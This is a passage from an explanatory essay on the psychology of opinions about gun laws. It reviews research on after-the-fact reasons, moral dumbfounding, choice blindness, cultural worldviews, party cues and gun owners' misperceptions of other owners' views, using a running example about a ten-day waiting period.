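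But when Kim first made people feel hostile towards the other party, or included insults in the message, they gave less weight to unwelcome information and more to welcome information, and the two parties disagreed more after reading the same thing. Kim assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences in values or prior knowledge can't explain the change. The friend in the waiting-period example may therefore be more persuasive with the same studies if he doesn't begin by mocking gun owners.

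## Reasons formed after the judgment

The friend in the waiting-period example could be polite, bring good studies and win the argument about suicides without changing the man's mind, because the man may never have opposed the bill for the reason he gave. Perhaps he disliked it as soon as he heard of it, and came up with "it would do no good" only when his friend asked him why.

People can be sincerely wrong about why they hold an opinion. Psychologists have shown this in experiments where they controlled what actually caused the opinion.

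### Mistaken reports of one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports several small studies. In one, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

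Another of their studies comes closer to a political argument. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and cold and rigid in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them find the features irritating. The man in the waiting-period example could be making the same mistake if he thinks he dislikes the bill because it is useless, but his dislike led him to that judgment.

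Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices mostly by finding a plausible cause for a choice like theirs, not by observing what went on in their minds. Their explanations are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but a stranger could have made the same guess.

A person's explanation of an opinion can be wrong without their noticing, but this research doesn't show that it usually is. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. The stockings study also concerned a subject on which few people have firm views. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's other studies found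 that participants did have some access to their reasons.

### Intuition first, arguments later

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made after-the-fact reasons the center of a theory of moral judgment. The model in Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, has four main steps, which would go like this for the waiting period:

1. The man hears that the state will make gun buyers wait, and it immediately feels wrong to him. Haidt calls this an intuition, a sense of approval or disapproval that appears without any awareness of having weighed evidence.
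2. The feeling produces his judgment that the bill is wrong.
3. His friend asks why, and he looks for arguments that support the judgment he has already made. He finds them among the reasons that people around him generally accept.
4. He and other people influence each other. His arguments may change his friend's mind, mainly by giving the friend a new intuition. The man's own feelings may also shift just because people he likes oppose the bill, even if they offer no argument.

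Haidt allows for two other paths, which he thinks are less common. A person may reason their way to a conclusion that goes against their intuition, especially if the intuition is weak. Or they may look at the question from someone else's position and have a different intuition. If the man imagined his brother trying to buy a gun on the worst night of his life, he might feel differently about the ten-day wait without learning anything new about its effects.

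Under the model, a link between factual beliefs and opinions may mean that the opinions shaped the beliefs. People who think life begins at conception usually oppose abortion, and some psychologists took this to show that the belief leads to the opposition. Haidt pointed out that the opposition might just as well lead to the belief. The direction of influence was also unclear for the gun policy experts, whose estimates of what the laws would do matched their opinions of the laws.

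If the model is right, people are mistaken to think that their judgments come from their reasoning, and mistaken to expect an opponent who has lost the argument to change sides. Haidt compares the second mistake to wagging a dog's tail by hand and expecting the dog to be happy. Each side gives reasons it considers excellent, sees that they have no effect, and concludes that the other side is closed-minded or insincere.

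Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact because much of his evidence came from outside moral psychology. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a later review, notes that most demonstrations of motivated reasoning concern people's views of themselves, whereas moral judgments are often about strangers. It still finds that moral judgments affect later reasoning, for example about whether a procedure was fair. The model also fits some policy questions better than others. Many people have strong feelings about abortion, but someone who has never thought about waiting periods may have no intuition to defend. Haidt expects two people's views to move closer together if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition.

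### Keeping a verdict without a reason

The best-known evidence for Haidt's model is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people stick to a moral judgment even though they can't give a reason for it. In an unpublished study, Haidt and two colleagues told about 30 University of Virginia students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while traveling. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. When students objected, an interviewer argued back. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, he could point out that the siblings had used birth control.

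*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said at the start that what the siblings did was OK, and 32% said so by the end. About two thirds still condemned it, and many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. The students also heard a story about cannibalism. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how the researchers invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign over their souls to the experimenter. The researchers expected them to refuse without being able to say why.

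Royzman and colleagues suspected that people's disbelief in the story had given them reasons all along. They asked 24 students to rate how believable several of the story's claims were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that sex would not harm their relationship and 20 to the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

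The researchers then interviewed 28 students in a similar way to Haidt. Of these, 21 disapproved of what the siblings did, and none changed their minds after hearing the counterarguments. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the answer that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standard. But all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

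When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, all agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed the interviewer wanted them to answer as if no harm could occur. The interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than it had changed their beliefs.

The friend in the waiting-period example could misread the man in the same way. If the man stops arguing about suicides, the studies may have convinced him, or he may just have noticed that his friend won't accept that answer. In the second case, he would keep opposing the wait because he still thinks it does no good.

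In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their judgment. Of 53 students, only 14 both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still said that the siblings' behavior was not OK. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her view of moral rules, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

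Another possibility is that people believe the siblings were lucky. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that the riskier people thought an act was, the more wrong they considered it. In an experiment with 636 people, they also used a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are cousins. Some participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the birth control failing. Others read about three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as the trip being to Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the act 5.04 for wrongness and the second group 4.57. A story about cannibalism gave a similar result.

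So thinking about risk can make a moral judgment harsher. But the effect was small, and the people who read about Switzerland still mostly disapproved, which the experiment doesn't explain. In another of the team's studies, disgust predicted people's judgments of the cousins better than perceived risk did, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.61. People who feel disgust may also look for risks.

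### Whether a reason people accept is the reason they had

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected that Royzman's team had counted a reason as the basis of a judgment whenever the person agreed with it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!" He agrees with the reason, but it isn't why he decided not to go.

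In their own study, 110 people judged the story of Julie and Mark, explained their judgment in their own words, and then read counterarguments. Twenty chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." When the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with either a reason based on harm or one based on moral rules, as Royzman's team had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had also given that reason themselves, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded.

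The stricter rule has some support. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 12 had agreed with a reason that should have led them to condemn it. Agreeing with a reason is therefore poor evidence that someone's judgment depends on it. However, some people are bad at putting their reasons into words, so a person who doesn't write down a reason may still have one.

The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions do. Royzman's team found one dumbfounded person, but with only 53 students, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. McHugh's team found eight out of 110, or about 7%. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier set of experiments, found that people admitted having no reason 17% of the time in interviews and 16% to 20% of the time in two later computer tasks, but these figures may include people who had reasons they didn't give.

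The same caution applies to research outside the West. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave four stories to 42 Chinese students and 181 Indians. In each group, about half said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. For any single story, the share was between 11% and 31%. The stories included two standard moral dilemmas with no sexual or food taboo, one about a man who steals a drug to save his wife and the other a version of the trolley problem.

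Real dumbfounding is probably uncommon, and it may be rarer still in arguments about guns. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that taboos leave people speechless because people learn that the forbidden acts are wrong without ever discussing why. People discuss gun laws all the time, so anyone who loses one argument can easily find another, which makes post-hoc reasons harder to detect in politics. Some political issues may be exceptions. Haidt reports that in a study of sexual morality with his student Matthew Hersh, conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded, and the two groups differed most over homosexuality, a political issue at the time.

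### Defending an answer one never gave

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden got around this problem by secretly changing people's answers and asking them to explain the new ones. If people defend an answer they never gave, their reasons can't be what led them to their original answer. The researchers call the failure to notice such a switch *choice blindness*. They first showed it with photographs of faces and later tested for it with moral and political opinions.

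In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. One was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When people turned the first page over, a strip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the glue and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

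The researchers asked people to read aloud and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones. In total, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues asked Swedish voters how they planned to vote and had them answer questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. As each voter answered, an experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favored the other coalition, then stuck it over the original. The voters explained some of the altered answers, saw a summary score that placed them in the opposing camp, and said again how they planned to vote.

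Participants noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false summary. The researchers counted 48% as willing to consider voting for the other coalition, with a margin of error of 9 points, compared with at most 10% in ordinary polls. That 48% includes about 10% who switched from one coalition to the other, 19% who went from a definite choice to being undecided, and others who were undecided from the beginning.

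Some of these voters may have gone along with the answers to avoid an awkward conversation, much like the students in Royzman's interviews. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* by asking about the same issues again later in the session and a week afterward. In the first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their opinions then shifted towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. Politeness doesn't explain this very well, because by then participants no longer had to contradict a false answer shown to them.

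These experiments support the idea that people can produce reasons to fit an opinion, and they suggest that many opinions are less fixed than they look. Someone who would resist an opponent's arguments for higher taxes may argue for higher taxes himself if he believes he already supports them, since he doesn't have to defeat an opponent or concede anything. In the experiment by Esberg and colleagues, people also changed their minds after writing an argument for the side they disagreed with, but they knew it wasn't their own.

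The effect has limits. Participants caught many of the reversals, and people can reasonably trust a form in their own handwriting more than their memory of a survey question. Many of the questions were also less personal than gun ownership is to a gun owner. A man who has spent years arguing against gun control would probably notice a form that showed him supporting it, but he might miss a switched answer about a ten-day waiting period.

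### Explaining how a policy works

Another approach is to ask people to explain how the policy works instead of their opinion of it. Most people think they understand how everyday things such as zippers and toilets work until they have to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested whether the same is true of policies, such as a national flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions.

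Participants rated their support for a policy and how well they understood it, explained in detail how it would work, and rated both again. After explaining, they felt they understood less, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinion did not have this moderating effect. In another experiment, after trying to explain the policy, people with strong views were less likely to donate to a group that shared those views.

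This suggested a simple way to moderate political opinions. In the dispute over the waiting period, the friend would ask the man to describe exactly how the ten days would affect someone determined to kill, or someone suicidal. The man could easily list more reasons for opposing the bill, but describing its effects requires knowledge he might not have.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications of the second and third experiments, with larger samples of 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

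The failed replications fit the idea of post-hoc reasons better than the original result did. In the replications, people lost confidence in their understanding of a policy but kept their opinion of it. If the opinion had depended on that understanding, they should have become less sure of it. But a person can reasonably support a policy they can't explain if they trust the experts who recommend it, or oppose one because they think it violates a right.

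### What such reasons are for

People may produce reasons after a judgment in order to persuade others. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to convince other people and for judging the arguments they make. If so, we should expect people to search mostly for arguments that support their own side, since those are the ones they need to win someone over. We should also expect them to be more careful with other people's arguments, which could mislead them.

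An experiment using the Lund group's method supports this. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people solve logic problems and write down their arguments. The researchers later showed each person one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. Of those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was invalid. People who rejected their own invalid arguments had been able to spot the flaws all along. Similarly, the man in the waiting-period example might see what is wrong with "anyone set on killing will find a way" if he heard a supporter of gun control use the same argument against a policy he likes.

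The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks the reasons are also useful to the person who makes them up. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he points out that habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do and often contain useful information. Suppose a hiker steps around a plant because her family always did. She then wonders why, and decides that it must be poisonous. That was not her reason at the time, but the plant may well be poisonous, and she can now warn someone else. Similarly, the man's dislike of the waiting period might come from growing up in a remote area where people sometimes needed a gun quickly. If he looks for reasons for the feeling, he may find a real drawback of the bill that its supporters have overlooked.

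Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that this isn't what people usually mean by rationalization. Cushman starts with an action and asks what would have made it sensible. More typically, a person favors a conclusion for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true, then looks for arguments to support it. A smoker who wants to believe that smoking is safe learns nothing useful about smoking by finding arguments that it is. Ellis and Schwitzgebel also think that Cushman's account obscures some of the harm rationalization does. In the waiting-period example, one harm is that the two men may spend an evening discussing a reason that never mattered and not examine the real one.

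A social explanation puts more weight on what other people expect. Haidt wrote that people begin to act like lawyers when someone demands a justification. The philosopher Daniel Williams extends this to politics in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, arguing that people often want to hold a belief for reasons other than its truth, but need a justification that seems adequate to them and to others. When many people want to hold the same belief, commentators, politicians and media outlets can earn money or status by supplying justifications for it.

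This could explain why people with strong views on guns seldom run out of reasons, since so many others are supplying them. It also fits the Californians who endorsed nearly every argument on their own side of the death penalty debate. On this account, a good refutation can have some effect even if the reason it refutes never caused the opinion. If a justification becomes embarrassing to repeat, people need another one, and an opinion with no respectable justification left might become socially risky to express.

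These accounts are compatible, and a single reason could serve several purposes, but they suggest different things for the friend to try. If the man is mainly trying to persuade, the friend might ask him to judge the same argument coming from someone else. If he is putting a lifetime of experience into words, the friend should ask where the feeling comes from. If he mostly needs something acceptable to say, the friend may have more effect on other listeners than on him.

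### Three tests for a post-hoc justification

Someone who keeps changing his reasons might be making them up, or he might have several good ones. These tests help to tell the difference, but each can mislead:

| Test | What suggests that the reason came afterward | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the reason | He accepts that the reason is false, and his opinion doesn't weaken at all. | He conceded the point without believing it. |
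| Reverse the choice | He thinks he gave the opposite answer, and defends it just as readily. | He is being polite, or never had a firm opinion. |
| Check which came first | He held the opinion before he had thought of the reason or heard it. | The reason has since become part of why he holds the opinion. |

The first test should measure the strength of the opinion as well as its direction. The man with five objections to a gun law stayed opposed after losing one of them, but his opposition weakened, so that objection was part of why he opposed the law. If it had only been a justification, his opposition would have stayed as strong. It would also have stayed as strong if he had still believed the objection, so a researcher should check that belief separately, preferably in private.

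The second test is hard to use outside a laboratory because it requires deception. It also provides limited evidence about the original opinion. A man who argues fluently for the waiting period after someone has switched his answer shows that he can invent reasons for an answer he didn't give, but he may still have had a real reason for his first answer. The test is most informative when he gives the same kind of reasons, with the same confidence, for his own answers and the switched ones.

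Checking whether the reason or the judgment came first requires a record made at the time, because people's memories of their own opinions are unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views and changed their opinions as a result. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. If the man says he has always opposed waiting periods because they don't work, he may be wrong about how long he has opposed them as well as why. A researcher could ask people about an unfamiliar gun law as soon as they hear of it, and again after they have heard the usual arguments. Reasons that appear only in the second interview can't have produced the opinions people gave in the first.

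But a reason that starts as an excuse can become one that the opinion depends on. In the Strandberg experiments, people who argued for an answer they had never given moved further towards it than people who only confirmed it. The man may have disliked the bill before he thought of arguing that it would do no good, then repeated the argument so often that his opinion came to depend on it. If so, his opposition should weaken when he accepts that the wait prevents suicides, and going through the studies was worth his friend's time.

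## Group identity and the cost of changing sides

If the man in the waiting-period example hunts with men who oppose every new gun law, he could lose their good opinion by supporting this one, whether or not it works. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks this kind of risk explains much of the disagreement about politically charged facts. This idea underlies identity-protective cognition, his explanation for how people read the table about concealed handguns.

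### What a change of mind can cost

Kahan's explanation rests on incentives. One person's opinion almost never decides whether a bill passes, so being wrong about the bill costs that person practically nothing. Losing friends over it can cost a good deal. Here is the comparison for the man if he came out in favor of the bill, with invented numbers that serve only as an illustration:

| What is at stake | Value to him | Chance that his support makes the difference | Expected gain or loss |
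| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A law that suits him better | $10,000 | 1 in 10 million | Gain of a tenth of a cent |
| 300 lives over ten years, at $1 million each | $300 million | 1 in 10 million | Gain of $30 |
| His place in the hunting group | $2,000 | 1 in 10 | Loss of $200 |

A selfish man would have no practical reason to get this question right. With these numbers, even a man who cares about strangers would lose more than he gained. But a small change would reverse the result. If the chance of losing his place were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $20, less than the $30 gain. So the result depends heavily on how his friends would react, and he could be wrong about that.

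The incentive can matter even if nobody does this arithmetic, since people learn from experience which opinions cause trouble. But the argument has a gap. The man gets into trouble only for what he says, so he could accept the studies in private and keep quiet on hunting trips.

Braman, Kahan and Grimmelmann (2005), in *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate*, suggest several ways a group's view becomes a person's own. Holding a belief that conflicts with one's commitments is uncomfortable. Feelings about guns affect how dangerous guns seem. Most people can't check a statistical study themselves, so they rely on people they trust, who mostly share their outlook. When a group discusses guns, members who disagree tend to tone down their objections to avoid censure, so everyone hears mostly one side.

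Trust can lead people to share their group's beliefs even when they have no wish to protect themselves. A man who believes his hunting friends because they know a lot about guns may end up with the same beliefs as a man who is afraid of losing such friends. Researchers can't tell the two men apart from a survey that records only their beliefs.

### Worldviews and opinions about guns

An earlier version of this idea started an argument among gun researchers. Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, used General Social Survey data on 12,378 Americans from 1988 to 2000. They built two scales to measure what they called cultural worldviews. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, based on questions about race, homosexuality, the military and the death penalty. The other runs from individualism to solidarism (a sense of collective responsibility), based on questions about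 spending on social and regulatory programs.

Kahan and Braman then checked how well the scales predicted opinions of a law that would require a police permit to buy a gun. Holding other traits at their averages, they estimated that 44% of moderately individualist people opposed such a law, compared with 9% of moderately solidarist people. The estimates were 21% for hierarchical people and 12% for egalitarian people. Together, the two scales predicted opinions better than party, ideology, race or region did, and only gender came close. Living in the South or in a city no longer made a statistically significant difference once they allowed for worldviews.

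Kahan and Braman concluded that opinions about gun laws depend more on what guns mean to people than on the effects of guns. To some people a gun stands for courage and self-reliance, and to others for male dominance and distrust of one's neighbors. Kahan and Braman thought these meanings affect which statistics people believe and how much the statistics matter to them. They pointed out that fear of crime was only weakly related to opinions of gun control, and that a substantial share of people who favor gun control to reduce crime don't expect it to reduce crime much. If they were right, more research on the effects of gun laws would settle little. They urged scholars to look instead for ways of discussing guns that people with different worldviews could accept.

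The percentages suggest less of a culture war than the paper's conclusion does. If 44% of individualists opposed permits, more than half presumably favored them. A majority in all four groups favored permits, though worldview predicted how large that majority was.

### Whether culture leaves room for facts

The economists Cook and Ludwig (2003), in *Fact-Free Gun Policy*, accepted that worldviews influence opinions about guns but denied that this rules out the influence of evidence. They compared the mistake to the old question "Do you walk to school or carry your lunch?", which presents two compatible things as alternatives. Mustard made much the same point in another reply, treating culture as one of several influences on beliefs about guns.

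Cook and Ludwig used surveys from the late 1990s to argue that contempt for guns does not fully explain support for gun control. About 82% of Americans wanted handgun registration and 77% wanted background checks for private sales, but only about 37% wanted to ban handguns for everyone outside law enforcement. Most gun owners also supported the moderate measures. If contempt were the whole reason, more of the people who favored registration should have favored a ban. Those people seem to have distinguished between policies, although they could have done so on principle as well as on evidence.

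Cook and Ludwig ran the same analysis on smoking and condom use, and the worldview scales helped predict both. Yet people had changed their habits a good deal as research on the health risks accumulated. A link between worldviews and behavior therefore doesn't show that evidence has no effect.

Kahan and Braman (2003), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, replied that health information had not caused the change in people's behavior. They cited reviews in which advertisements about the health effects of smoking did little, while advertisements that attacked the tobacco industry worked. When California replaced its anti-industry advertisements with health warnings, the decline in smoking slowed, and smoking eventually rose. This is suggestive, but a smoker can accept that smoking causes cancer and still be unable to quit. Kahan and Braman also granted that clear, consistent information has a moderate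 effect on how risky people think smoking is. For the gun debate, that would mean evidence can change factual beliefs, even if something else determines what people do about them.

A second dispute was about how much the worldview scales explained. Fremling and Lott (2003) noted in *The Surprising Finding That "Cultural Worldviews" Don't Explain People's Views* that all the traits in the analysis together accounted for 8% of the variation in opinions. Without the worldview scales, the figure was 6.4%, so the scales added only 1.6 percentage points.

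Kahan and Braman answered that a factor can matter a great deal even if it explains only a small percentage of the variation. Suppose that 64% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 36% of those who don't. Doctors would want that drug, but if the two groups are the same size, the correlation between taking it and surviving is only 0.28. Squaring that gives 0.08, so the drug explains 8% of the variation in survival. This is a good answer to the claim that culture hardly matters, but it doesn't address Fremling and Lott's other objection, that the study had no measure of what information people received. The unexplained 92% could include the influence of facts, but it could also be chance or careless answers to a single survey question.

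Kahan and Braman called their evidence on this point circumstantial. They argued that if people formed their views from information, those views wouldn't line up with worldviews, because there is no reason to think that people with one worldview have more information, or understand it better, than people with another. But people can respond equally to a fact and still disagree, as when a study moves both sides by the same amount. The two sides also know different things. In Stagnaro and Amsalem's experiment, supporters of gun control had much more to learn about the facts that favored their opponents than about those that favored their own side.

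Another problem is that the scales include opinions about the death penalty and government spending, so part of the finding is that people's opinions on some policies predict their opinions on gun control. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, a founder of the theory Kahan and Braman used, worried that their questions made hierarchy look like bigotry. She also thought that people who respect authority should welcome gun control, since it gives the authorities more power. Kahan and Braman conceded that their measure of hierarchy needed work.

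In the 2005 article, Braman and colleagues agreed that people care about both the effects of guns and what they symbolize. They argued that culture still comes before facts, because people choose factual beliefs that match their group's. To illustrate, they simulated a society of 10,000 people in four cultural groups. In each round, a person who holds the minority view in their group switches with a probability equal to the majority's share of the group, so a minority share of m shrinks on average to m × m. In a group of 2,500 that starts with 1,000 dissenters, about 400 would be left after one round, 64 after two and 2 after three. Groups that start with slim majorities on opposite sides soon disagree completely, whichever side is right.

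The simulation shows how quickly conformity could divide people, but it isn't evidence that conformity does, because the rules guarantee the result. Nobody ever leaves the majority, and evidence has no effect in this version. The majorities for permits suggest that real groups keep far more of their dissenters. The gun training that Stagnaro and Amsalem tested also moved opinions a little without changing what guns mean to people. Kahan and Braman were probably right that statistics persuade less than researchers hope, but their data couldn't show that statistics don't persuade at all.

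### How gun ownership became a political identity

Owning a gun doesn't have to be part of a person's politics. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argued in *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2019) that the National Rifle Association worked for decades to make it political. He compared editorials in the association's magazine, *American Rifleman*, with letters about gun control in newspapers. The editorials described gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic, ordinary citizens under threat from people who despised them. Letter writers who opposed gun control often described themselves in similar terms. Some of the influence could have run the other way, since an association also learns from its members how they like to see themselves.

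If Lacombe is right, a new gun law can feel like an insult even to an owner it would hardly affect. The man in the example may take the waiting period to mean that people like him can't be trusted, and studies of suicides don't address that objection.

But gun owners differ in how much the identity matters to them. Susmann, Dixon and colleagues (2022) surveyed 195 owners for *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation* and found that those who identified more strongly as gun owners had more negative views of background checks and waiting periods. The correlations were modest, about 0.26 and 0.30. These owners were also more likely to share their views with others, with a correlation of 0.43. An owner who judges what other owners think by what he hears from them will therefore hear disproportionately from those who oppose these laws.

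### Party cues and hostile settings

Political parties can influence opinions in a similar way. A *party cue* is information about where a party or its leaders stand on a policy. In an experiment in Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), participants read about either a generous or a strict welfare program. Their support depended almost entirely on which party they thought favored it, though they denied that this had influenced them. They may have been protecting their standing as good liberals or conservatives. They could also have assumed, reasonably, that politicians who shared their values had studied the program more closely than they had.

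Party cues seem to have much less effect on opinions about guns. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry with 3,000 American adults in fall 2024. Most participants read about a fictional mass shooting. For some, the story ended with a Republican politician either offering condolences, blaming mental illness and violent criminals, or supporting red-flag laws. Everyone then gave their opinion of six gun policies, such as licenses for buyers and rules about locking up guns.

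None of the three responses changed support for any of the policies by a statistically significant amount, even among Republicans. Nor did they change what people thought causes gun violence. Menon said the complete lack of effect surprised the team. In the simplest version of the party explanation, Republicans oppose gun laws because their politicians do, so a Republican's endorsement of a red-flag law should shift support at least somewhat.

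These results call for some caution because one sentence from one politician is a weak cue compared with years of speeches and television. Many participants also had little room to become more supportive, since 77% of those who read no story already supported red-flag laws. Most Republicans in the survey supported nearly all six policies, so their politicians seem to disagree with them on these questions. As in the experiments with senators by Esberg and colleagues, people who already have an opinion apparently don't change it just because a politician speaks up.

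A hostile setting may matter more than a cue. In the second of Kim's experiments on the Affordable Care Act, people first did a short writing task. Some wrote about why their own party dissatisfied them, and others about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. They then read a message for or against the law. Some versions were polite, while others made the same points but added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". The table shows how far the messages moved people's attitudes towards the law, in percentage points:

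| | Criticized their own party and read a polite message | Disliked the other party, read insults, or both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message that suited their party | 4 | 7 |
| Message that did not | 6 | 3 |

In the hostile settings, Democrats and Republicans ended up about 5 points further apart than if they had read nothing about the law.

The insults alone would be weak evidence for identity-protective cognition, because an abusive writer also seems less trustworthy. The writing task is stronger evidence. Republicans who had criticized their own party moved 6 points towards the law after reading the polite case for it, while those who had written about their dislike of Democrats didn't move after reading the same message.

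People in the calmer condition had just criticized their own party in a writing task, which may have made them unusually open-minded. But both parties also moved towards the evidence in Kim's first experiment, which had no such task. These experiments were about health insurance, which is a more serious limit. Repeating them with evidence about gun laws would be worthwhile, since many gun owners have a personal stake in those laws as well as a party loyalty.

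Hostility roughly halved the effect of unwelcome evidence, but people in the hostile settings still moved an average of 3 points toward what the evidence supported.

### What gun owners believe about other gun owners

The man in the illustration risked $200 because he thought there was a 1 in 10 chance of losing his place in the group. Gun owners often overestimate how much other owners oppose gun laws, which could lead them to overestimate that kind of risk. In January 2019, Dixon and colleagues asked a national sample of 508 adults about three policies and had them guess what percentage of gun owners supported each one. *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* gives the results. Between 63% and 91% of owners supported the policies, but the average guesses were much too low:

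| Policy | Owners guessed too low by | Non-owners guessed too low by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background checks for all gun sales | 27 points | 31 points |
| Waiting periods | 23 points | 24 points |
| Safe storage | 18 points | 12 points |

Owners were hardly better at guessing than everyone else. So at least one of the man's hunting friends may well privately favor the waiting period and keep quiet for the same reason he does.

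The researchers then told some participants the true level of support among gun owners, which was 85% for universal background checks and 77% for mandatory waiting periods. This raised support for the two policies by 6% to 15% among 400 gun owners, in addition to the 4% to 7% increase among students mentioned earlier. These increases are in average ratings on a six-point scale, so they don't mean that up to 15% of owners changed sides.

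The correction did not change people's behavior. Students who read it were no more likely to sign a petition or take a sticker in favor of background checks. Gun owners who read it were no more likely to sign a petition or give part of a $20 payment to a group that lobbies for the policy.

It isn't clear that fear of disapproval explains the increase in support. If it did, we would expect the correction to raise public support more than private support. But the two rose by similar amounts, and among gun owners the increase in public support for background checks was not statistically significant. The students also became more supportive, though only 13 of the 354 owned guns and the rest had no standing among gun owners to protect. Perhaps people took the numbers as a sign that the policies were reasonable. If most gun owners accept a waiting period, it is probably less of a burden than its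 opponents say.

Susmann and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on gun owners, one with 195 people and the other with 696. Owners who didn't see the poll results guessed that about half of gun owners support waiting periods, while those who did guessed 70% to 72%. Seeing the results also made owners see non-owners as less different. On a seven-point scale of how much the two groups overlap, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.96 in the first experiment and from 3.12 to 3.90 in the second.

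The researchers also asked owners whether they would work with others to promote the two policies. The correction made no difference in the first experiment, but it increased willingness in the second and in the combined data. Hostile feelings followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the first experiment was too small, or that it ran too soon after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when party divisions were especially prominent. In the second experiment, the correction increased willingness to work with both fellow owners and non-owners, which fits the idea that some owners had felt alone in their own group. But owners only said they would work with others, and the earlier experiments are a reason to doubt that they would do it.

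### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

When the man says waiting periods do no good, he might be stating a belief or saying which side he is on. Researchers call the second kind of answer *expressive*. If many answers are expressive, surveys exaggerate how much the two sides disagree about facts.

One way to find out is to pay people for correct answers. *Do you really believe that* (Farjam and Bravo, 2024) describes earlier work by Bullock and colleagues, in which small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Prior and colleagues found something similar for questions about the economy. Robbett and Matthews found that members of opposing parties were more likely to give different answers to a factual question when they voted on it anonymously as a group than when they answered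 alone. In a vote, as in the hunter's case, one person's answer has little effect on the result, so a person loses little by giving the answer that favors their side.

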